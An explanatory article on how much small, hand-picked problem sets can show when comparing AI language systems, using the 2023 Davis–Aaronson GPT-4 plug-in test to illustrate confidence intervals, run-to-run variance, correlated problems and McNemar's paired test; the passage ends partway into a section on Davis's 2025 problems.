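# Comparing two AI language systems on a small, hand-picked set of problems: what the results can and cannot show

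## What does it mean to compare two AI systems on a small set of problems?

In a small-set comparison of AI systems, someone gives two systems the same few dozen problems, marks the answers and counts how many each system got right. The systems are usually built around a large language model, a program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text in reply to text. One person can write the problems in a few days and read every answer in full, which is impractical with a test of ten thousand questions. But the final count may mean much less than it appears to.

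In the summer of 2023, computer scientists Ernest Davis of New York University and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin tested two versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, on 105 of their own mathematics and science problems (*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, 2023). They published the problems, the marks and an unusually frank account of how little they could conclude from the marks.

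### Systems, problems, runs and scores

A test of this sort compares whole systems rather than language models alone. A system is the model together with the tools it can call (such as a calculator or a web search), its settings, the wording of the prompt, and the time and money it may spend. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes the same view of agents, meaning models that can act through tools. It describes evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together". A harness is software around a model that may split a problem into steps, check the work and call the model many times before it returns one answer.

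The package can matter a good deal. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, reported results for five systems on ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Even a single setting may make a difference. Davis (2025), in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored about 83% with web search on and 65% with it off. It is unclear whether searching caused the gap, since Davis saw signs of an actual search on only one problem, which the system got wrong. Still, anyone who reports such a score has to say which package produced it.

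A problem is a single question with a criterion for a right answer, and a run is one attempt by a system at a problem. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so a second run at the same problem may give a different answer. Some testers therefore combine several runs. The website that accompanies Davis and Aaronson's test describes another 2023 experiment, in which Tanuj Kumar and Mikhail Kats gave GPT-4 with Code Interpreter 13 university problems, ran each ten times and took the most frequent answer. All 13 answers chosen this way were right, but a single run might have done worse. Other testers run each problem only once. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this with five agents and fifty physics problems to save time and money, and warned readers to keep the resulting uncertainty in mind.

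A system's score is the sum of its marks over the whole problem set. If the markers allow partial credit, the score can include a fraction, such as 8.25 out of 32.

Where the problems came from matters as well. Suppose that someone wants to know how well a system handles first-year university physics. The whole class of such problems is the target population. One way to sample it would be to list every exercise in ten standard textbooks and let a random number generator choose fifty. Another tester could apply the same rule and get a comparable fifty, and statistical theory would say how far the score on fifty problems is likely to lie from the score on the full list. (The full list is itself only a stand-in for first-year physics, but readers can at least inspect it.)

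People who hand-pick a set of problems rely on their judgement or taste, writing problems that strike them as interesting, tedious, or likely to trip up a machine. These may well be better than textbook problems, but nobody can say what they are a sample of. Davis conceded this about his twenty problems of 2025, which he described as neither random nor representative of "any definable category of math problems". He set himself rules for writing them, then kept two problems that strained the rules just because he liked them.

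Many sets fall in between. Chandra and colleagues wanted their fifty problems to represent theoretical physics, and they kept problems that AI agents could already solve. But the collection also depended on which experts the organisers knew and invited, and on which branches of physics more readily yield hard calculations with checkable answers.

### Five claims, from weak to strong

"A beat B" can mean several things. In rough order of how much evidence they need, a comparison might have to support any of these claims:

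1. A did better on these answers.
2. A would do better on these problems again.
3. A is better at this kind of problem.
4. A is better in general.
5. A understands the subject and B does not.

Saying that system A did better than system B on these answers requires only a correct answer key and even-handed marking. Saying that A would do better on the same problems again is a prediction. If both systems' answers vary from run to run, a lead of one or two problems can disappear when the test is repeated, even if neither system has changed.

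Anyone who says that A is better at a kind of problem has to name the kind and give some reason to think that the chosen problems represent it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats performance on the whole kind as a separate quantity to estimate. As the news site ExecutiveGov summarises the distinction, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions (a benchmark is a standard problem set that many testers share), and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The same marks can give a fairly firm estimate of benchmark accuracy but a shaky one of generalized accuracy, because the second estimate also depends on which questions ended up in the set.

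Even among the strongest AI systems, the one that is better at one kind of problem may not be better at another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on indices from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed on software engineering by 164 to 167. Someone who tested the two models only on programming tasks could have correctly concluded that Claude Fable 5.1 was better at programming, then wrongly assumed that it also ranked higher overall.

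The claim about understanding concerns how a system arrives at its answers, while the other four concern how many it gets right, now or later, on few problems or many. One system might work out a problem while another reproduces a solution from its training data, and both would get the same score.

The list is not ordered by logical implication. "A is better in general" can be true while "A did better on these answers" is false, because a system that is better in general may still lose on thirty particular problems. A small test can therefore also make the better system look worse.

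### The 2023 test of GPT-4 with two plug-ins

Before the test, Aaronson was on leave from his university to work for OpenAI and was very excited about what language models could soon do, while Davis had often been sceptical of OpenAI's claims. In a blog post, *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson called the project an "adversarial collaboration", meaning research that people who disagree carry out together, and wrote that both of them wanted to test their preconceptions against reality. By his account, they saw the same thing, but Davis focused mostly on the shortcomings. Whoever picks the problems for a test can tilt the result without intending to. Having a sceptic and an enthusiast each write problems and both endorse the marks gives some protection against one person's bias, although problems chosen by two people are still not a representative sample.

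The systems were GPT-4 with the Wolfram Alpha plug-in and GPT-4 with the Code Interpreter plug-in. A plug-in was an add-on that let GPT-4 send requests to other software. Wolfram Alpha is an online service with powerful algorithms for symbolic mathematics and large databases of scientific facts. Code Interpreter let GPT-4 write and run Python programs.

The comparison between Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter was partly accidental, and nobody chose the problems to distinguish between the two systems. Davis and Aaronson began testing Wolfram Alpha alone on June 28, 2023. They had nearly finished two of their three problem sets by July 9, when they learned that OpenAI had announced Code Interpreter three days earlier. They ran those two sets on Code Interpreter within days, and tested both systems on the third set between July 27 and August 2.

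Davis wrote the "Arbitrary Numerical" set, 32 problems whose answers are numbers or, in four cases, vectors. The science is mostly at the level of high school or a first university course, but each problem combines many details of no particular interest. Aaronson called them "pure pain" problems. Both systems solved one that places a random point in a 100-dimensional box with sides of length 100 and asks for the probability that the point lies within distance 1 of the boundary. The point is farther away than that only if all 100 of its coordinates fall between 1 and 99. Each coordinate does so with probability 0.98, so the answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

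The "Calculation-Free" set, also by Davis, has 53 problems that a person with a map or an encyclopedia could answer without pencil and paper. The problems cover eclipses as seen by an astronaut on the moon, distances, rivers, whether three cities lie in clockwise order, and satellite orbits, and seven are sorting tasks. In one problem, Joe says that he and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and that they live 100 miles apart. Both systems answered that he could not be telling the truth, but he could, since the lake is long and the two may live at different points along it.

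Aaronson wrote the "Motivated Numerical" set, 20 problems of the kind that might come up in conversation among people who like physics. One, which he thought of on a flight, was how much time an airliner would save between New York and Tel Aviv if it could fly at its usual speed through a straight tunnel in the earth. The answer is about 52 minutes at 550 miles per hour. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha got it right, but Davis reported in a comment under Aaronson's post that GPT-4 with Code Interpreter concluded that the tunnel would be slightly longer than the route over the surface.

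The two authors wrote all the questions and answers before any testing, and neither had used GPT-4 with the plug-ins before. They later reworded some ambiguous problems and ran them again, which they say they did because of the problems themselves, not because of the systems' answers. They also deleted one problem after both systems had attempted it, because they discovered that its correct answer was an open question in coding theory. They started a new chat for nearly every problem so that one exchange could not influence the next, but they asked the twelve clockwise questions one after another in a single conversation. They gave no worked examples in their prompts, and they read and marked all the output by hand.

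No people took the test, so there is no human score to compare with either system's. Davis and Aaronson put the systems at the level of "a middling undergraduate student", but a footnote makes clear that this was a guess.

| Problem set | Written by | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | Davis | 32 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Calculation-Free | Davis | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
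| Motivated Numerical | Aaronson | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Code Interpreter scored higher on both of Davis's sets, and Wolfram Alpha scored half a point higher on Aaronson's. In total, Code Interpreter scored 58 out of 105 and Wolfram Alpha 53.25. The scores in the middle row make both systems look better than they are, because most of those problems have only two possible answers and random guessing would earn about 22.6 points. Code Interpreter scored about 12 points above that level and Wolfram Alpha about 8. Looking at the individual problems on which the two systems' results differed gives a better idea of whether the difference is meaningful.

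The choice of numerical problems affected the scores more than the choice of plug-in. The systems scored 26% and 31% on Davis's 32 numerical problems, and 72% and 69% on Aaronson's 20. Switching plug-ins changed the score by at most seven percentage points on any set, while switching between the two authors' numerical problems changed it by about forty. Someone who saw only Aaronson's problems would therefore have thought both systems fairly strong, when they did poorly on Davis's.

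Davis and Aaronson declined to name a winner. They described their collection of problems as "quite unsystematic and arbitrary, as well as small", and the absolute scores as "meaningless in themselves". Even if one system had solved everything and the other had failed abjectly, they wrote, that would have been a poor reason to call the first better in general, let alone to say that it "understands" the material and the other does not. They said that neither plug-in seemed decisively superior on problems like these and that each could solve some the other could not, but they considered their test too small to settle which was better even at this kind of problem. They thought the part worth publishing was their reading of the individual answers, which suggested some strengths, such as solving problems that need only a single formula, and some weaknesses, such as handling problems that people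 tend to solve by picturing them.

They were less cautious about the plug-ins' benefit, and felt confident that GPT-4 with either plug-in was significantly stronger than GPT-4 alone. This belief was reasonable, given what the plug-ins could compute, but it is the boldest comparison in the paper and the 105 problems do not test it. They admitted that they had run few tests on GPT-4 alone and had no experimental evidence for the claim.

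The systems tested in 2023 are now out of date. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same problems to a newer OpenAI model in September 2024 and credited it with 24 of 32, 48 of 53 and 18 of 20. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex harness with web access, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 unpublished research problems that Chandra and colleagues had collected. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without help from AI. OpenAI stopped supporting plug-ins in April 2024, so nobody can now test the original two systems on the 105 problems again, and only the surviving marks can help show whether Code Interpreter would have kept its small lead.

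## How far can chance move a score on a few dozen problems?

GPT-4 with Code Interpreter earned 10 marks on Davis's 32 numerical problems. On 32 new problems of the same kind, the same system might have earned 7 or 13 by chance. A second run on the original 32 could also have produced a different total. Chance affects the score more when many of the problems resemble each other, because a system then tends to get whole groups of them right or wrong together.

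The standard formulas for these effects assume random sampling of problems from the target population. Davis and Aaronson did not choose their problems this way, but random sampling is a useful starting point because it is the favourable case. When people pick problems by hand, their taste adds an error that no formula can measure.

### The interval around one score

Suppose that a system would solve a fraction p of all the problems in the target population. A tester draws n problems at random and marks each answer right or wrong. The score will differ from one draw to the next, and its typical distance from p, called the standard error, is

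√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a system can solve half the problems in the population, its score on 30 of them has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so quadrupling the set to 120 only halves the error, to 4.6 points.

The tester does not know p, so the simplest approach is to use the observed score in its place and go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, since about 95% of a bell curve lies that close to its middle. A score of 15 out of 30 gives an interval from 32% to 68%. This "normal approximation" works acceptably in the middle of the scale but badly near the ends. For example, a system with a true success rate of 90% gets exactly 29 out of 30 about one time in seven. The interval then runs from 90.2% to 103%, which includes impossible rates and narrowly excludes the true one.

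The trouble is that the method uses the observed score twice. A lucky score is too high, and it also makes the estimated standard error too small, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. (At 30 out of 30 the interval would have no width at all.)

The Wilson interval avoids this by computing a separate standard error for every candidate value of p. If s is the observed score, the interval contains each p for which

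|s − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 15 out of 30, the lowest true rate that passes is about 33%. At that rate, the standard error on 30 problems is 8.6 points, and 1.96 standard errors is about 17 points, the distance from 33% to 50%. The highest true rate that passes is about 67%. For 29 out of 30, the interval runs from 83% to 99%, which includes the true rate of 90%.

Another good method is Bayesian. The tester starts by treating every true success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the marks. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, and the tester cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% to get an interval. For 15 out of 30, the distribution is Beta(16, 16) and the interval is again about 33% to 67%. So a system that solved half of 30 random problems might be able to solve as little as a third of the population or as much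 as two thirds.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often each kind of interval fails. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples.) They invented 100 systems with known true success rates, spread evenly at random between 0 and 100%. For each system they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems), or 80,000 tests in all. They computed intervals from the simulated marks and checked how many contained the true rate. They repeated all of this five times.

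Even with 100 problems, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Beta intervals contained it close to 95% of the time even on very small sets, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. The simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Beta method assumes, which favours that interval, but the Wilson interval makes no such assumption and also did well. Both take a line or two of code, so there is little reason to use anything else on a few dozen problems.

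On Davis's 32 numerical problems, the Wilson interval is about 18% to 49% for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter and 14% to 43% for GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha. Both intervals are slightly too wide because partial credit makes marks vary less than all-or-nothing marking would. They mostly overlap, but a proper comparison should also take into account that both systems attempted the same problems.

### Two small sets that later results overtook

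*WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) tested language models on a word game, using sets of 50 and 1,500 puzzles. The player has 100 guesses to find a secret word and learns after each guess how close it was in meaning. Qwen 3, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, found the word in 36% of the 50 puzzles but only 18% of the 1,500. Llama 4 found it in 16% of both sets. The smaller set alone would have suggested that Qwen 3 led by 20 percentage points, but its lead on the larger set was 2 points.

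The luck of the draw probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The Wilson interval for 18 puzzles out of 50 runs from 24% to 50%, which excludes 18%. A system with a true rate of 18% would solve 18 or more of 50 random puzzles only about once in 500 tries, which is very unlikely even for the most extreme of several models. GPT-4.1 also did better on the small set (42% against 35%), as did a simple word-similarity program that McDonald and Emami wrote for comparison (50% against 39%). The 50 puzzles may therefore have been somewhat easier than the rest.

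Llama 4's identical scores are also partly due to luck. Its 8 out of 50 is compatible with any true rate from 8% to 29%, so its score could easily have differed by five points or more on 50 new puzzles. On 1,500 puzzles, the range for Qwen 3 is only 16% to 20%.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and counted how often each model preferred the proposal that an experienced researcher had rated higher. The scores were close to what guessing would produce. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 60%, with a Wilson interval of about 50% to 69%.

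A coin would agree with the researchers on 37 to 55 of the 92 pairs about 95% of the time, which is 40% to 60%. Fable 5 was therefore at the very edge of what guessing can do, and the other 18 models were all inside it. The number of models matters here. If all 19 had tossed coins independently, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time. (Real models share habits, which lowers that figure somewhat.)

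Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it saw one proposal at a time. Their post about *TASTE* also reports 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which gives an interval of roughly 58% to 78%. But this is the part of the test where the model did best, so the 69% is weaker evidence than a score on the whole test.

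*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* describes Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun of the test, in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results, from 92 pairs, are hardly enough to show that the newer models judge research worse than Fable 5 did. A model that only guesses will score below 50% about half the time, and its score becomes surprising only under about 40%. Fable 5's lead in August was barely distinguishable from luck, so the ranking could have changed without any difference in ability. The evidence for a gap between Fable 5 and people is stronger. Other researchers agreed with the reference judgements an estimated 77% of the time, although that estimate rests on just 85 pairs and its uncertainty interval runs from about 67% to 85%.

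### What more runs can and cannot fix

Many testers respond to an unstable score by running the system again. This helps with only part of the uncertainty. A system may solve one problem nine times in ten and another only one time in ten, so each problem has its own success rate. Call the variance of these rates across the target population B, for "between problems". Call the average variance of a single answer around its problem's own rate W, for "within problems". The two always add up to p(1 − p). If a tester draws n problems and runs the system k times on each, the standard error of the average score is

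√((B + W/k)/n)

Extra runs divide W but leave B as it was. Extra problems divide both.

If the system solves half the problems in a population 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its overall rate is 50%. Each problem's rate is 0.4 away from the average, so B is 0.4², or 0.16. W is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. These values give the following standard errors.

| Problems | Runs at each | Answers to mark | Standard error (points) |
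|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 7.5 |
| 30 | unlimited | unlimited | 7.3 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 6.5 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 |

Sixty problems with one run each give a better estimate than thirty problems with any number of runs. Repeated runs would help more if the system's results varied more from run to run, but they could remove all the uncertainty only if the system had the same chance of solving every problem.

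More runs help a lot if the question is only how the system would do on these same 30 problems again. B then drops out, because the problems are fixed. In the example, the standard error is 5.5 points with one run per problem and 1.7 points with ten.

Several groups have measured how much scores on competition mathematics vary between runs. They often use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on the 2024 AIME problems and on 40 problems from another American competition. Scores varied widely between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

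Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points, but 15 points is too high for a standard deviation on 30 problems. The standard deviation is largest when a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and even then it would be only 9.1 points if the answers were independent. The 15 points are more likely the difference between the best and worst of the 20 runs, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points, or a little over one problem.

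Chance can still move scores enough to mislead people. Several research teams further trained the same small version of DeepSeek-R1 and reported higher AIME scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the resulting models under common conditions, the gains fell within the range of the original model's chance variation. They advise averaging at least ten runs on sets of this size.

A score averaged over several runs can still vary by chance. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, from September 2026, gives eight-run averages for two small models on four competition sets, and repeats each average with three different seeds. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, a spread of nearly seven points. On AIME 2025, its three averages were within 2.5 points of each other. OLMo-3-7B-Think's averages differed by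 1.2 to 3.8 points, depending on the set. With all four sets pooled, neither model's average moved by more than 1.3 points.

The share of problems that a model solved at least once in its eight tries was less stable. For Qwen3-1.7B on the Harvard–MIT problems, it was 46.7%, 33.3% and 50.0% with three different seeds, so changing only the seed shifted the count by as many as five problems. A tester who reports the best of several attempts should expect such swings, because a problem solved once by luck counts as much as one solved on every try.

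The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), about a reasoning model from Microsoft, has evidence of variation both between runs and between sets of problems. Accuracy on AIME 2025 varied widely between runs for every model its researchers tested, and they warn that two separate batches of five runs may look quite different. They also tested models on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, with five runs each. Scores differed greatly from year to year, and most models did substantially worse on the problems from 1994 and 2025, although the exam has kept much the same form. Someone who used only the 1994 problems would have thought less of most models, and more runs on those problems would not have corrected that impression.

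### When problems resemble each other

The formulas so far treat every problem as a separate piece of evidence. Hand-written sets often break this assumption, because an author can easily write several variations on one good problem. In Davis's Calculation-Free set, eight questions vary a single scene in which an astronaut on the moon watches an eclipse. A system has a good chance at all eight if it places the earth and sun correctly, but may fail most of them if it doesn't.

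Statisticians handle this with an effective number of problems. Suppose a set of n problems consists of groups of m variants, each group from a different source. Every mark has the same variance v, and marks from different sources are independent. Marks on two variants from the same source have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the system always gets both right or both wrong.

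The total mark for one group has variance

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv(1 + (m − 1)r)

The mv is what the m marks would contribute separately. The rest comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of marks that tend to rise and fall together. There are n/m groups, so the variance of the whole total is nv(1 + (m − 1)r), and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

v(1 + (m − 1)r)/n

A set of independent problems would have variance v divided by their number. The related problems are therefore worth

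n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0, this is simply n. If r is 1, it is n/m, the number of sources.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, Florida State University, 2026) tested the formula on real results. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to produce variants of school arithmetic problems with different details, such as names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer each variant many times, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from the results. Some sets used one variant from each of 100 templates, while others used more variants from fewer templates. All sets had the same mix of difficulty.

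| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score | Effective number of problems, taking r = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 100 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 57 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 25 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 13 |

With only ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Scores had become more than three times as variable, but the intervals' average width hardly changed, at about 13.5 points from end to end, because the usual calculation ignores which problems share a template. A tester comparing two models on such a set could see a ten-point difference caused only by the choice of templates.

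The value of 0.74 for r is the median of Qiu's estimates from trial data. With this value, the formula gives scores from ten templates 2.8 times the variability of scores from 100. On problems not used in the estimates, the measured ratio was 3.5. Most of the discrepancy arose because the 100-template sets included a large share of all existing templates, so their scores varied less than the formula assumes. This also explains why the coverage of their intervals exceeded 95%. After Qiu corrected for the limited supply of templates, the predicted ratio was 3.49, compared with a measured 3.52.

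Overlap matters much less when problems share only a general subject. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, using the published results of 129 AI systems. The correlation between tasks from the same project was typically about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects were worth about 26 random ones, whereas by the formula, forty variants of two arithmetic templates would be worth fewer than three.

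Nobody has measured the correlation r for Davis's eight eclipse questions. If it were 0.74, the eight would count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.74), or about 1.3, independent problems. Writing more of them would barely help, since at that correlation even an unlimited number of variants on one scene would count as only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, independent problems.

The true correlation is probably lower. Qiu averaged 16 answers to each problem, which removes most of the run-to-run noise, while single answers from GPT-4 would have kept all of it. A system may also understand one part of the eclipse scene and not another, or give the same reply every time and be right whenever that reply happens to fit. If r were 0.3, the eight questions would count as 2.6 problems, and if r were 0.1, they would count as 4.7.

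The eight answers are also not enough to determine r, because they come from one system on one scene, and the correlation depends on how much results differ between scenes. A common repair is to treat each group as a unit when computing the standard error, but in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations this still gave intervals that were too narrow when the set was small. Qiu had more success widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r), with r estimated from earlier tests. On the arithmetic problems, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. But r depends on the model as well as the problems, so an estimate from one system may not suit another.

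Problems in some sets overlap, which the formula doesn't account for. The 92 pairs in *TASTE* come from only 50 proposals, and a single proposal may appear in as many as ten pairs. (Before *TASTE* imposed that limit, one proposal appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.) A model that badly misjudges a proposal that appears ten times can lose up to ten marks for one mistake. If the 92 pairs carried only as much information as 60 independent ones, a number chosen purely for illustration, the interval around Fable 5's score would widen to about 47% to 71%. Guessing would then be a plausible explanation for the score rather than a borderline one.

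The same arithmetic applies to Davis's Calculation-Free set, which includes the eight eclipse questions and twelve about clockwise order. If r is 0.3 within each of these families and the other 33 problems are all independent, the 53 problems are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter led by 3.5 marks on this set, less than half of what a system could gain or lose on the eclipse questions alone.

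## When do two systems' results on the same problems differ by more than chance?

Suppose two systems attempt the same 30 problems, and one solves 20 while the other solves 13. Whether luck could explain the difference depends on which problems each system solved. The first system may have solved everything the second did and seven more. If two equally good systems disagreed on seven problems, one system would solve all seven only once in 64 times. Alternatively, the first may have solved 17 problems that the second missed, and the second 10 that the first missed. Luck would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. An interval around each score would be the same in both cases because the totals are the same.

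### Why only the disagreements count

Two systems' scores differ only because of problems that one solves and the other misses. If system A solves b problems that system B misses, and B solves c that A misses, then A's score minus B's on n problems is (b − c)/n. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, items on which two measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them.

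Problems that both systems solve or both fail don't help to show which system is better, but they do affect the size of the gap. If the systems differ on six problems and the same system solves all six, its lead is 60 percentage points on a set of ten problems but 0.6 points on a set of a thousand.

Comparing the systems problem by problem also removes some noise. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and this effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller (2024) recommended this approach for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Kotawala (2026) measured the benefit on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. A method that did not match the two models' results by problem typically called for about 2.15 times as many problems to detect the same gap.

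### The exact paired test

The standard small-sample method is the exact form of McNemar's test, named after Quinn McNemar, who published the original version in 1947. It treats the disagreements as coin tosses:

1. Mark each system's answer to each problem as solved or not solved.
2. Count the problems that only A solved (b) and those that only B solved (c), and ignore the rest.
3. Assume that the systems are equally good, so that each of the b + c disagreements is equally likely to favour either one.
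4. Find the probability that a fair coin tossed b + c times would give the losing side as few wins as it got, or fewer.
5. Double the result, because a lead for the other system would have been just as noteworthy. If it comes to more than 1, use 1.

With m disagreements, of which the losing side won k, the p-value is

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2ᵐ

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m disagreements. For a 5–1 split, there are 64 equally likely sequences of six tosses. One gives the losing side no wins and six give it one win, so p is 2 × 7/64, or about 0.22.

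By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. Reaching that level takes at least six disagreements. If five disagreements all favour the same system, p is 2/32, or 0.0625, and if six do, p is 2/64, or 0.031. With nine disagreements the split must be at least 8–1, and with twenty it must be at least 15–5.

The formula doesn't include the number of problems in the set. In the October 2026 First Proof results, one system solved nine of ten problems and another solved seven. Whether they disagreed on two problems or four, the exact test could not have shown a significant difference.

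Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test because it is too conservative. A test at the 5% level may raise a false alarm in up to 5% of comparisons between equally good systems. In their calculations for sets of 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test did so only 0.9% of the time on average, and never more than 2.8%. The average includes many cases with success rates near 0 or 100%, where disagreements are rare. They prefer a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value, giving 0.031 for a 5–0 split. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 situations they examined, but of the two tests, only the exact test guarantees a rate of at most 5%. The choice between them matters only in borderline cases.

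### Recounting the 2023 scores

Davis and Aaronson published the mark for every problem, so anyone can apply the test to their results. On the Arbitrary Numerical set, both systems fully solved problems 1, 8, 22, 25 and 31. Only Code Interpreter fully solved problems 5, 6, 11, 13 and 26, and only Wolfram Alpha fully solved problem 20. This is the 5–1 split from the example above, which has a p-value of 0.22.

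Wolfram Alpha also earned 0.75 marks on each of problems 10, 14 and 21, where Code Interpreter earned nothing. If these count as solved, the split becomes 5–4, p rises to 1, and the weak evidence for Code Interpreter disappears.

Another option is to use a test that keeps the partial marks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that includes one. The test randomly reverses the sign of each difference in marks and finds how often the total difference is at least as large as the observed one. The two systems' marks differ on nine problems, so there are 512 possible combinations of signs. In 272 of them, one system leads by at least the actual gap of 1.75 marks, so p is 0.53.

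On Aaronson's Motivated Numerical set, Wolfram Alpha had the higher total, 14.3 to 13.8, but Code Interpreter got the higher mark on four problems and Wolfram Alpha on only three. Wolfram Alpha led because it won all three of its problems by a full mark, while Code Interpreter won three of its four by only half a mark. If only full marks count as solutions, Wolfram Alpha wins three problems to one, and p is 0.63.

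The table below gives the same count for every set. In every row except the first, a higher mark counts as doing better, however small the difference.

| Problem set | Code Interpreter better | Wolfram Alpha better | No difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical, full marks only | 5 | 1 | 26 | 0.22 |
| Arbitrary Numerical | 5 | 4 | 23 | 1 |
| Calculation-Free | 13 | 9 | 31 | 0.52 |
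| Motivated Numerical | 4 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| All 105 problems | 22 | 16 | 67 | 0.42 |

Code Interpreter's overall lead of 58 to 53.25 is therefore well within what luck could produce. Even the p-value of 0.42 probably overstates the evidence slightly. Ten of the 22 differences on the Calculation-Free set come from the questions about clockwise order, which Davis and Aaronson asked in a single conversation with each system, so those ten probably provide less information than ten independent differences would.

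### A gap that 32 problems did reveal

Davis gave the Arbitrary Numerical problems to OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and counted 24 right answers. o1-preview solved all six problems that GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha had fully solved, plus 18 that it had not. That 18–0 split gives a p-value of about 0.000008. Against GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, the split was 14–0, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

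The count of 24 is slightly doubtful. Davis listed eight wrong answers, but his discussion also describes mistakes on problem 12, about a pendulum, and problem 20, about two bank accounts. If problem 20 counts as wrong, the split against Wolfram Alpha is 18–1. If both do, it is 17–1, and p is still about 0.00015. Counting Wolfram Alpha's three scores of 0.75 as full solutions as well would make the split 15–2, with a p-value of 0.002. Unlike the comparison between the two plug-ins, this result does not depend on a few debatable marks.

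The result on the Motivated Numerical set was less clear. The newer model, o1-preview, fully solved 18 problems, including all 13 that GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha fully solved. This is a lead of 25 percentage points, but the systems differed on only five problems. A 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.0625 by the exact test, just above the conventional limit of 0.05, and 0.031 by the mid-p version.

A tiny p-value makes luck an implausible explanation for a difference but doesn't identify the cause. The problems and answers had been online for about a year when Davis tested o1-preview, and he noted that they could have been in its training data, though he doubted that this had much effect. The exact test can't determine whether it did, since a system that had memorised the answers could also have won 18–0.

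### Davis's 20 problems and his 5% figure

In June 2025, Davis tested three variants of ChatGPT on 20 mathematics problems, 17 of them new and three from his earlier tests. The problems ranged from plane geometry and number theory to calculus and real analysis. He wanted them to be unlike standard exercises, to require no outside facts about physics, and to be solvable by a talented but not exceptional mathematics student using material from high school or early college courses. He was the only person who tried the problems, and he guessed that a capable second- or third-year student would score 80% to 90%.

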